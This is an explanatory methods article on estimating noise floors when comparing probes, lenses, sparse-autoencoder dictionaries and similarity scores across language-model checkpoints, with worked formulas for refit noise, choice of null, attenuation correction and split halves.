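# Noise floors for comparing probes, lenses, dictionaries and similarity scores across model checkpoints

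## What a comparison between checkpoints measures, and why it needs a floor

Training adjusts a language model's numerical weights step by step, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and it can come from pretraining (the long first phase, on general text), fine-tuning or a later stage. A few developers publish whole series of checkpoints, such as those for the Pythia models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits these series with making the systematic study of training possible. Researchers compare checkpoints to learn which concepts a model came to represent, when it did so, and whether a later stage of training changed those representations.

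These comparisons start from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Every token has a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 in Olmo 3 7B, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so most researchers fit an artifact, an object estimated from activations to help interpret them.

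### Probes, lenses, dictionaries and similarity scores

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at one layer. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property is essentially a direction in activation space. Difference-in-means takes the least compute to find such a direction. It subtracts the average activation over examples without the property from the average over examples with it. Researchers compare probes across checkpoints by their accuracies or their directions. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

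A lens turns an intermediate layer's activation vector into a list of likely words from the model's vocabulary. Some lenses reuse the model's own output matrix. Others, such as the Jacobian lens, need a matrix fitted for each layer. The Jacobian lens averages, over many prompts, how a small change at one layer carries through to the end of the model. A comparison of fitted lenses across checkpoints can use the matrices themselves or the words and directions they yield.

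A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions out of a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. When each checkpoint has its own dictionary, comparing checkpoints means finding which features in each dictionary have a counterpart in the other. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on two or more models or checkpoints. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the appeal of crosscoders as their potential to sort features into those new to the fine-tuned model, those only in the base model, and those in both.

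Similarity scores compare two whole sets of activations with a single number, without measuring individual concepts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in activation space, ignoring any rotation of that space. It doesn't require fitting a probe or a dictionary, but the score still depends on which inputs are used.

### Three things inside one difference

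All of these results depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as which texts are used and, for a dictionary, which random seed sets the starting values. Fitting the same artifact to the same checkpoint again with a new seed, a new sample of data or both is called a refit, and it produces a somewhat different artifact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods are therefore statistical estimators, and that their findings need uncertainty estimates as any other statistical estimate does.

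Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of circuits, the subnetworks that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. They redrew the dataset 100 times, reran the whole discovery procedure on each draw, and found that the circuits were highly unstable. They distinguish this sampling variance from sensitivity to the analysis recipe, such as the choice between a median and a mean. Analysing two checkpoints with the same recipe removes recipe differences but not sampling variance.

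When a probe, lens or dictionary fitted to an early checkpoint differs from one fitted to a later checkpoint, the difference has three parts. Some of it may be change in the model, which the researcher wants to measure. Some is random estimation noise, which also appears between two fits to the same checkpoint. The rest is systematic bias, a distortion the score produces every time, which more data and more refits don't remove.

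Bias is harder to notice because the refits agree with each other. The dataset page *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* documents an example using Jacobian lenses at 24 checkpoints. The lens for a randomly initialised model had a raw cosine similarity of 0.509 with the lens for the fully trained model, which looks like substantial agreement even though the first model had learned nothing. The cause is the residual stream, which passes much of every vector through to the end in any transformer, trained or not. Subtracting that pass-through lowered the score to 0.008. The raw cosine therefore badly understates how far training moved the lens.

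In *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), the bias reverses the sign of a trend. Wilam measured how strongly the neurons of a code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, responded to 169 elements of Python as pretraining progressed. The response shrank for 148 elements in raw units, but grew for 144 in units of each neuron's ordinary spread, because the spread itself was shrinking. Redrawing the prompts would not reconcile these trends.

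The noise floor is the difference a comparison measures when the model has not changed. The direct way to find it is to fit the probe, lens or dictionary twice at one checkpoint and run the usual comparison on the two fits. The excess change is what remains of a measured difference between checkpoints after accounting for the floor. The floor accounts only for random variation. If a pass-through inflates a score between checkpoints, it also inflates the score between refits.

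### The simplest model of the noise

Suppose that a checkpoint has a true direction $s$ for some concept, the one that unlimited data would give. A fit returns $r = s + e$, where $e$ is noise that averages zero, has no preferred direction and is independent from one fit to the next. Let the expected squared length of the noise be $v$ times the squared length of $s$. Two refits are then $r_1 = s + e_1$ and $r_2 = s + e_2$, and their cosine is

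$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\|r_1\|\,\|r_2\|}.$$

Multiply out the numerator and it contains $\|s\|^2$ plus three terms that involve noise. Those three average zero, and in a space of thousands of dimensions they are usually small as well, since random vectors there are nearly perpendicular to everything. The denominator gets no such relief. The noise lengthens both vectors, so each squared length averages $(1+v)\|s\|^2$. Hence

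$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(r_1, r_2)] \approx \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

With $v = 0.1$, the expected cosine between two refits is 0.91, an angle of about 25 degrees. With $v = 0.5$, it is 0.67, or 48 degrees. The model has not changed in either case. Each refit is closer to the true direction (cosine 0.95 for $v = 0.1$ and 0.82 for $v = 0.5$) than to the other refit, because the other refit has its own error.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for $v$ when comparing difference-in-means directions. If $n$ examples per class in $d$ dimensions are split into two halves and a direction is computed from each, then $v = 4d/(n\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the distance between the two class means divided by the spread within a class along one dimension. The noise grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with more examples or greater separation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with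 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, $\rho$ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers, which puts $v$ between about 0.006 and 0.022 and the expected cosine between 0.978 and 0.994. The measured cosines between halves were within 0.0008 of the formula's predictions at every layer.

This artifact has very little noise, but the floor still matters because the published cosines are also close to 1. Varshney questions an earlier report that a model's refusal direction, which separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, survives quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) with a cosine of 0.996. Comparing a model before and after quantization has the same form as comparing two training checkpoints. The earlier report did not give its sample size. Extrapolating to that larger model, Varshney estimates that 512 prompts per class would put the floor at either 0.992 or 0.997, depending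 on how class separation grows with the model's width, so 0.996 could be above or below the floor. The extrapolation rests on one small model, and if both fits used the same prompts, part of the noise cancels and the right floor is closer to 1 than either figure. Both caveats are further reasons for caution about the 0.996 result.

The formula assumes that the fits scatter around one true object, which is reasonable for a difference of means but doubtful for a dictionary of thousands of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. In that case, more data may not bring the refits closer together. A researcher can still measure the floor by refitting, but can no longer calculate it from a simple expression in $v$.

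### What 0.70 means

A similarity score needs two reference points. The first is refit similarity, the score when nothing has changed, which is the noise floor on a similarity scale. The second is the chance level, the score for two unrelated objects. Setting these at 1 and 0 is usually wrong. Refit similarity is below 1 for the reasons above. The chance level is near 0 for the cosine of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions (typically within about 0.016), but it was 0.509 for the raw lens comparison.

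Suppose a researcher compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning and gets a similarity of 0.70. Two refits at the same checkpoint score 0.95, and unrelated models score 0.10. An unchanged model would have scored about 0.95, so fine-tuning changed the features a good deal. If the researcher compares 0.70 only with the chance level of 0.10, the similarity looks high, and they wrongly report that the features were unchanged. Comparing with the chance level tests only whether the two models have anything in common.

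If the similarity between checkpoints is still 0.70 but refits score only 0.71, there is no longer any sign of change, but a reader who measures from 1 would report a 30% loss of similarity.

Real scores behave like this too. Wilam took the 5% of neurons most responsive to Python's "for" when it opens a loop, and the 5% most responsive to the same word inside a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. The two sets overlap by about 0.25. Random sets of that size overlap by 0.05, and sets from two independently drawn batches of loop prompts overlap by 0.87. The overlap between the two uses of "for" is thus five times chance, but less than a third of the overlap between batches of the same use. For the Olmo lenses, two separate samples of 25 prompts at one checkpoint agreed to 0.9870, and lenses 1,814 steps apart in late training agreed to 0.9735. About half of the second score's shortfall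 from 1 therefore appears even when no training separates the lenses.

Terminology varies between papers. Varshney's floor is called a "reliability ceiling" in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Wilam also calls it a ceiling, which makes sense because it is about the best score one can expect on a similarity scale. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with deliberately implanted quirks, takes its "noise floor" from control models with unrelated quirks, so it is closer to a chance level. For SAEs, this floor was so high that it left little usable signal. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) defines the floor of a probe score as how well simple facts about the input predict the property without looking inside the model.

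### Claims that rest on the difference

Researchers use these comparisons to argue that training created a concept, moved it or removed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of Olmo models. The directions from the three post-trained stages have a similarity of at least 0.998 to one another, but their similarity to the base model's direction is only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The paper concludes that post-training stabilises a direction already present in the base model.

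The claim that the direction was "already present" depends on the chance level, and 0.72 is far above what random directions would give. The claim that it then moved depends on the noise floor. Independent noise with $v$ around 0.39 in both fits would produce 0.72 even if the direction had not moved. That is many times the noise Varshney found, so real movement seems likelier, but harmful and harmless prompts are an unusually easy contrast, and a subtler property could be much noisier. A refit at the base checkpoint would settle whether the direction moved. The 0.998 does not, because fits on the same prompts can share their errors.

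Sometimes the floor strengthens a claim. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, reports that the set of neurons carrying each Python construct is still changing after two trillion tokens of training. Redrawing the prompts also changes the set, so this finding would be unconvincing without a floor. Wilam measured the effect of redrawing and found that the set changed more between checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart, by a median of 8.56 times as much early in training and 3.56 times as much somewhat later.

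Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating claims that a feature exists in only one model as hypotheses.

Refits measure how repeatable the fitting is, but not whether a second training run would have produced the same result, which also matters when attributing a difference to training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, reran the training itself. They recorded which SAE features are active together in Qwen3-1.7B and measured how far fine-tuning shifted that pattern. The shift from the base model was 0.057 to 0.061, while two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The shift from ordinary supervised fine-tuning was therefore larger than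 the difference between seeds. The shift from a light course of reinforcement learning did not exceed the difference between its own seeds, although the model had improved at its task, so Chen and colleagues report that they failed to detect a change, not that there was none.

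## Choosing what to hold fixed and what to vary

A noise floor depends on what the researcher repeats. Wilam drew new prompts for an unchanged model, while Chen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, so their noise floors are not interchangeable. Before choosing what to repeat, the researcher decides whether each checkpoint gets its own probe, lens or dictionary.

### One artifact per checkpoint or one for all

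The most direct design is to fit a new probe, lens or dictionary at every checkpoint. Each artifact then suits its own checkpoint but also has its own fitting error, so the comparison includes all of the refit noise. With dictionaries, some features will also have no match in another checkpoint's dictionary just by chance.

Starting each fit from the previous one reduces this noise. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trains SAEs across pretraining in this way, relying on activations changing gradually between checkpoints. The floor for such a chain is hard to guess, because two dictionaries look alike partly because one began as a copy of the other, yet the extra training moves features even if the model does not change. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes a suitable control, which trains the starting model's SAE further by the same recipe on activations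 from that same frozen model and records how far it moves. The released files include chains of seven such steps, which let the effect of retraining build up as it does in a real chain. The seeds vary only the SAE training, so the control does not show whether a second fine-tuning run would have moved the features as far.

Reusing one artifact unchanged at every checkpoint avoids refitting. For example, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that uses a 256-feature SAE trained on the base model and then frozen. At every fine-tuning checkpoint, the SAE encodes the average activation over the same 115 neutral prompts, and the baseline measures drift as the shift from the base model's encoding.

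This design has no refit noise, but the fitting error doesn't vanish. Let the carried-over artifact be a direction $w = s + e$, where $s$ is the true direction and $e$ the error, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the model's activation on one input. The reading changes by

$$w \cdot \Delta = s \cdot \Delta + e \cdot \Delta.$$

If the model has not changed, $\Delta$ and the measured difference are both zero, so the floor is exactly zero. When the model changes, the $e \cdot \Delta$ term reappears, and the size of the measured change depends on which fit the researcher carried over. Repeating the comparison with several fits from the first checkpoint shows how much the result varies between fits.

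The greater danger is bias, because the artifact may fit the later checkpoint worse. Suppose a probe has 95% accuracy at the checkpoint it was trained on and 80% at a later one. The model may have lost the information, or it may represent it along a different direction. If a new probe trained at the later checkpoint reaches 95%, the information is still there and only the direction changed. It therefore makes sense to run both designs.

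Dictionaries can transfer quite well. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B needed further training on only 5 million chat activations to compete with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. But that further training is a refit, so it brings back some refit noise. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning while their distribution shifts. If so, a frozen dictionary could still reconstruct the activations accurately even when the fine-tuned model uses its features differently.

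Fitting one dictionary jointly to both checkpoints, as a crosscoder does, removes the need to match features afterwards. The seed and the data still affect which features appear, and the sparsity penalty can make a feature shared by both checkpoints look exclusive to one. Training a crosscoder on two copies of the same checkpoint reveals some of these distortions.

Fine-tuning often changes the model and the relevant text together, which complicates all three designs. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, separates these effects by continuing to train one dictionary on either the new dataset or the new model and tracking how its features change in each case. The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets used to train them.

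### Repeating the fit, the data or the training

A null is a comparison in which the effect of interest is absent by design. The easiest null for a refitted artifact is to change only the optimiser seed, which tests whether the fitting procedure would have reached the same result from another starting point. Dictionaries often differ between seeds. Chen and colleagues cite an overlap of about 30% between the features of SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds. The seed has no effect on a difference in means, because the calculation involves no randomness, and it barely affects a logistic-regression probe trained to convergence. A researcher who varies only the seed for those two artifacts will find a noise floor of about zero and count all the sampling noise as change in the model.

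Fitting on a fresh sample of text includes sampling noise in the measured variation. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the data changes, using the Jaccard index (the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either). Across three small models and three tasks, circuits from bootstrap resamples (samples drawn with replacement from the original dataset) had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

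This order is odd because, for a simple average, two bootstrap resamples differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so we would expect the first two figures to be close. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than individual connections are to sampling noise. The datasets may also have differed in size or makeup, and the paraphrase figure leaves out one of the three tasks. Whatever the cause, an overlap of 0.70 between two checkpoints would look like change against a floor of 0.790 but not against one of 0.561, so the floor has to come from the same kind of data draw as the comparison.

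The noise floor also has to come from the same model and settings as the comparison. Circuits in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, were less stable than those in the smaller GPT-2. On one Llama model, changing only the analysis settings cut the overlap with a typical circuit to as little as 0.07.

New prompts from one design vary less than a new dataset would. Wilam built "twin" sets of prompts that share their core code and differ only in the code around it. Between twins at one checkpoint, the sets of neurons that respond most to a Python construct overlap by 0.84, so 16% of the set changes even with the model held fixed. This floor measures how much the result depends on the surrounding code. It excludes variation from using different cores, which Wilam estimates separately by resampling them.

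A neighbouring checkpoint requires no extra training compute if the developer has saved one. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of benchmark scores, considers four ways to measure noise: new initial weights, a new order of training data, the scatter between checkpoints over a whole run, and the scatter over the last few checkpoints. It adopts the last because it needs no further training. Scatter among neighbours is the right null for deciding whether a change exceeds the ordinary movement of training over a short stretch. It is too strict a floor for deciding whether the model changed at all, because it subtracts the real change between neighbours along with the noise. In Wilam's data, the first two checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, differ in 54% of the set beyond the twins' 16%. The excess is still 19% for the last pair with that spacing, at about 84 billion tokens.

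Of all the ways to repeat an experiment, retraining the whole model takes the most compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training code packs documents into batches, so these runs can't separate the two effects.

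Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with spikes in the training loss and poor final scores. A random pair of these ten runs would include at least one outlier 38% of the time, so a noise floor estimated from a single pair can be badly off.

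*PolyPythias* has many training seeds but no refit floor. It fitted new probes for seven linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between consecutive probes, which fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. It did not compare this with the angle between two probes fitted at the same checkpoint. In the simple noise model of the previous section, refits are already 20 degrees apart when $v$ is only 0.06, though this is a rough guide because the model describes single directions and these probes have several. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't remove the effect of fitting noise, because an angle is never negative and the noise in each run pushes it up. The angle roughly follows the learning rate, which is some evidence of real movement because there is no obvious reason for pure fitting noise to do so, but we don't know how much of the final 20-degree angle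 is movement.

The floor from retrained models also varies between layers of the same model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures from scratch, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They compared the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They matched each head in one model with the head in the same layer of another whose attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts were most similar, and recorded the cosine similarity. In an eight-layer model, this averaged about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered the similarity, and the AdamW optimiser, which handles weight decay differently from Adam, raised it in the deeper models. The chance level for these scores is well above zero, because attention weights are never negative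 and each head gets the best of several possible partners, so 0.70 is weaker agreement than it sounds.

Two checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and much of their training history, unlike independently trained models. A real difference between checkpoints can therefore be smaller than the difference between two separate models. Full retraining suits claims about what a training recipe generally produces. For a claim about fine-tuning, researchers should repeat only the fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint, as Chen and colleagues did. They found no earlier study of reinforcement learning's effect on model internals that compared the reported change with the spread across repeated runs. One study they reviewed covered six preference-training methods and three model families but did not make that comparison.

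### Random models and shuffled labels

Some nulls remove what the model learned, or the link between text and label, and check whether the method still finds something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test of this kind. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and then runs the same analysis on $B$ copies with random weights. The p-value is

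$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_b$ is the score on random copy $b$ and the numerator counts the copies that do at least as well as the trained model. With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random models each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them) and remains after passing through random layers.

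In the third task, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. Because the random copies kept the trained embeddings, this null isolates what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested the whole model, and the effect would have looked much larger.

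Shuffling labels tests whether a probe can score well without a real link between text and label. Wilam includes it as a separate check from the twins. For similarity scores, shuffling the rows of one activation table breaks the pairing of inputs and gives a chance-level score. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries for the same purpose.

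All of these test whether there is anything to find, not whether it changed between checkpoints. Suppose probes score 90% and 92% at two checkpoints, and 70% on random models. Both results are far above the null, but whether the two-point gap is real depends on how much scores vary between refits. It is also wrong to report a change because only one checkpoint passes the test. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06, for example, are compatible with no difference between the checkpoints.

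The same formula can test for change between checkpoints with a different null, one that doesn't use the random models. $T_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the distance between artifacts from two checkpoints, and each $T_b$ becomes the distance between two refits at one checkpoint.

### When both checkpoints see the same prompts

Most researchers run the same prompts through both checkpoints. An unusual batch of prompts then shifts both results in a similar way, and part of the shift cancels when they take the difference. For any two measurements $A$ and $B$,

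$$\operatorname{Var}[A - B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A, B].$$

The last term is zero for separate samples and positive when the same prompts push both measurements in the same direction.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this can matter for test scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance if their results are treated as separate samples. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers, to remove the randomness in each model's output, lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also uses 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that start from the same checkpoint. There is no meaningful difference when the samples are treated as separate, but the difference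 is 3.5 standard errors when the tasks are paired and the results are averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

These are test scores, but shared prompts affect fitted directions too. Take the noise model from the previous section, with the same true direction at both checkpoints, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two fitting errors. The expected cosine becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(r_A, r_B)] \approx \frac{1 + cv}{1 + v}.$$

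With $v = 0.1$ and separate prompts, $c$ is 0 and the expected cosine is 0.91. With shared prompts, $c$ might be 0.9, which gives 0.99. Suppose the measured cosine between checkpoints is 0.95 on shared prompts. A researcher whose floor comes from separate prompts compares 0.95 with 0.91 and reports no sign of change. That floor is too strict and hides a real change, because an unchanged direction would have scored 0.99 on the shared prompts.

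The correct value of $c$ is hard to find because it depends on how similarly the two checkpoints respond to each prompt. Fitting twice at one checkpoint on the same prompts doesn't measure it. If the method has no random seed, the two fits are identical and their cosine is 1. One solution is to fit the first checkpoint on one half of the prompts and the second on the other half, then compare their cosine with the cosine between two fits to the separate halves at one checkpoint. Splitting the prompts makes the comparison noisier, but the noise floor then matches it. Another solution is to resample the prompts many times, refit both checkpoints on each resample, and measure how much the difference between the fits varies.

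The opposite mistake is to vary too little. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) is still one of the clearest illustrations. The researchers trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and measured gender bias by how closely each model's tendency to link occupations with men or women tracked real employment figures. They then trained each model further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds before this further training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Comparing each model with its own earlier version still showed an average drop of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

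Sellam and colleagues next trained 25 new models on the swapped text from scratch. Average bias was again lower, at 0.192 against 0.256, but these models had no earlier versions to pair with. Resampling only the training seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference. Resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The low p-value therefore depended on treating those 60 occupations as the only ones of interest.

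An SAE comparison has the same weakness if each checkpoint's dictionary is trained on different text but the floor comes from retraining with new seeds on one text. This can happen unintentionally, for instance when the researcher analyses responses that each checkpoint generated. Seeds are not necessarily the larger source of noise. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed and found more significant differences than question sampling would predict on one benchmark, and fewer on another. A smooth curve of scores over training doesn't rule out noise from the choice of questions if every point uses the same ones, because other questions might have given a different curve.

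### Which null for which question

The table assumes that the analysis recipe and the sample size stay the same throughout.

| Research question | Null to compare with | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a refitted artifact change between two checkpoints? | Refits at one checkpoint with new seeds and new data | The checkpoint and the source of the text |
| Did it change on these particular prompts? | Refits with new seeds only | The checkpoint and the prompts |
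| Did a dictionary move because the model changed or because of further training? | The same further training on the unchanged model | The model and the starting dictionary |
| Would other prompts of this kind give the same answer? | New prompts from the same design | The checkpoint and the prompt design |
| Was the change unusually fast for this stage of training? | Nearby checkpoints the same number of steps apart | The training run and the prompts |
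| Did the fine-tuning recipe cause the change, or the luck of one run? | Repeated fine-tuning with new seeds | The base checkpoint and the recipe |
| Does the finding hold for models trained this way in general? | Independent training runs | The architecture and the training recipe |
| Did training create anything here at all? | Models with random weights | The architecture and the inputs |
| Could the probe have fitted arbitrary labels? | Shuffled labels | The activations |
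| Does a similarity score depend on matching inputs? | Shuffled rows | Both sets of activations |

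## Calculating the floor from repeated fits

After choosing a null, the researcher fixes the similarity score, the analysis settings and the data budget, which is the amount of text each fit uses. A floor from fits on 1,000 prompts is too strict for comparing fits on 5,000, because fits on more prompts are less noisy.

The researcher next fits the artifact $K$ times at each checkpoint, with a new seed and a new sample each time. Both checkpoints need refits because training can change the amount of noise as well as the thing being measured. With $K = 5$, there are 10 pairs of fits within each checkpoint and 25 pairs between the two. The average similarity over the 10 pairs within a checkpoint is that checkpoint's refit similarity, and the average over the 25 pairs is the similarity between checkpoints. The researcher then calculates what the similarity between checkpoints would have been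 if the model had not changed, subtracts the observed similarity, and reports the difference as the excess change, with an interval.

Every refit has to repeat any choice that depends on the data, such as which layer to use. Otherwise the floor leaves out the noise from that choice. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and used the best of 29 layers. To measure how much picking the best layer inflates the score, Vicidomini shuffled the labels 200 times and searched all the layers again each time. The score was AUC, the chance that a true statement ranks above a false one. It averaged 0.588, although it should be 0.5 for shuffled labels.

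In the example used for the rest of this section, repeated fits have a similarity of 0.90 at the first checkpoint and 0.80 at the second, and the average cosine between the two checkpoints is 0.75.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the true directions at the two checkpoints, and let each fit add independent noise whose expected squared length is $v_1$ or $v_2$ times that of the true direction. As with two refits, the noise adds almost nothing to the dot product on average, but it lengthens both vectors. The measured cosine $c$ is therefore smaller than the true one:

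$$c \approx \frac{c_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+v_1)(1+v_2)}}.$$

The refit similarities are $r_1 \approx 1/(1+v_1)$ and $r_2 \approx 1/(1+v_2)$, from the first section. Substituting them gives

$$c_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}.$$

Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. In the running example, $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80}$ is 0.85, the score expected if the direction had not changed. Dividing the measured 0.75 by 0.85 gives 0.88, which reduces the angle from 41 degrees to 28. Noise therefore explains part of the difference, but the direction also moved.

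Vicidomini uses the same ceiling, $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, to compare how 14 models arrange their truth directions for different kinds of fact. A model's refit similarity is the average agreement across the six pairs formed by its four sampling seeds. Refit similarities ranged from 0.764 to 0.917 for the kinds of fact the models knew well enough. The average agreement between models was 0.798 after correction for the ceiling. Vicidomini always reports the raw value beside the corrected one, and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

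Shared noise can make the correction fail. If both checkpoints see the same prompts and their errors have correlation $q$, the correction returns about $c_{\text{true}} + q\sqrt{v_1 v_2}$. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the equivalent result for correlations, where shared errors contribute to the covariance. If $v$ is 0.1 at both checkpoints, $q$ is 0.9 and the true cosine is 0.92, the corrected value is 1.01. A researcher who rounds this down to 1 would report no change between the checkpoints, even though there was one.

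Leaving out pairs that share a sample fixes this. If the five fits at each checkpoint use the same five samples, that removes 5 of the 25 pairs. Vicidomini does this for the main results and keeps the matched pairs as a control. Sharing a sample raised the agreement between two models by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016. Those were the study's two most reliable models, so the effect could be larger for noisier ones.

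Biased fits are harder to correct because refits share the bias. For the Jacobian lens of the untrained Olmo model, dividing the raw cosine of 0.509 by a refit similarity of 0.99 gives 0.51, which is still inflated by the pass-through.

The correction also becomes unstable when refit similarity is very low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1. The correction cannot be calculated when the estimated similarity between refits is negative. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero in that case, which makes clear that the data cannot support a comparison.

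Some probes are in this range. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between language models and corrected the cosines for noise. Probes that gave extra weight to directions where activations vary little had refit similarities of 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for difference-in-means probes. At 0.08, the correction multiplies the measured cosine, and any error in it, by 12.5. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the 95% interval for corrected agreement was 0.329 to 0.559 with the unstable probes and 0.466 to 0.524 with difference-in-means.

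Running more refits with the same amount of data per fit gives a more precise estimate of a low refit similarity but does not raise it. Rouder and colleagues similarly point out that testing many people on few trials each gives a precise but badly biased estimate. A researcher with a refit similarity of 0.1 should use the compute for more data per fit, or choose a more stable artifact.

Even at high refit similarities, the corrected value is less certain than the raw one because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are themselves estimates. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that includes this uncertainty. If $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors of $c$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

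$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{r_1 r_2} + \frac{c^2}{4 r_1 r_2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{r_1^2} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{r_2^2}\right).$$

Suppose the three standard errors in the running example are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. The corrected cosine of 0.88 then has a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.95. Treating the refit similarities as exact would give a narrower interval of 0.84 to 0.93. Moss's formula assumes that the three estimates are independent, which is not quite true when they all come from the same fits. Resampling the fits, described below, avoids this assumption.

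### Split halves

Researchers often lack the text or labels for several full-size samples. They can instead split one sample in two, fit the artifact to each half and compare the results. But each half has only half the data, so its noise is $2v$ instead of $v$. The similarity between halves is therefore

$$r_{\text{half}} \approx \frac{1}{1+2v}.$$

Solving this for $v$ and putting the answer into $r = 1/(1+v)$ gives the refit similarity at full size:

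$$r \approx \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts a similarity of 0.80 between halves into 0.89 between full-size fits. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, applies it to profiles of which questions each model gets wrong more or less often. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the lowest similarity between halves was 0.60, which the formula raises to 0.75.

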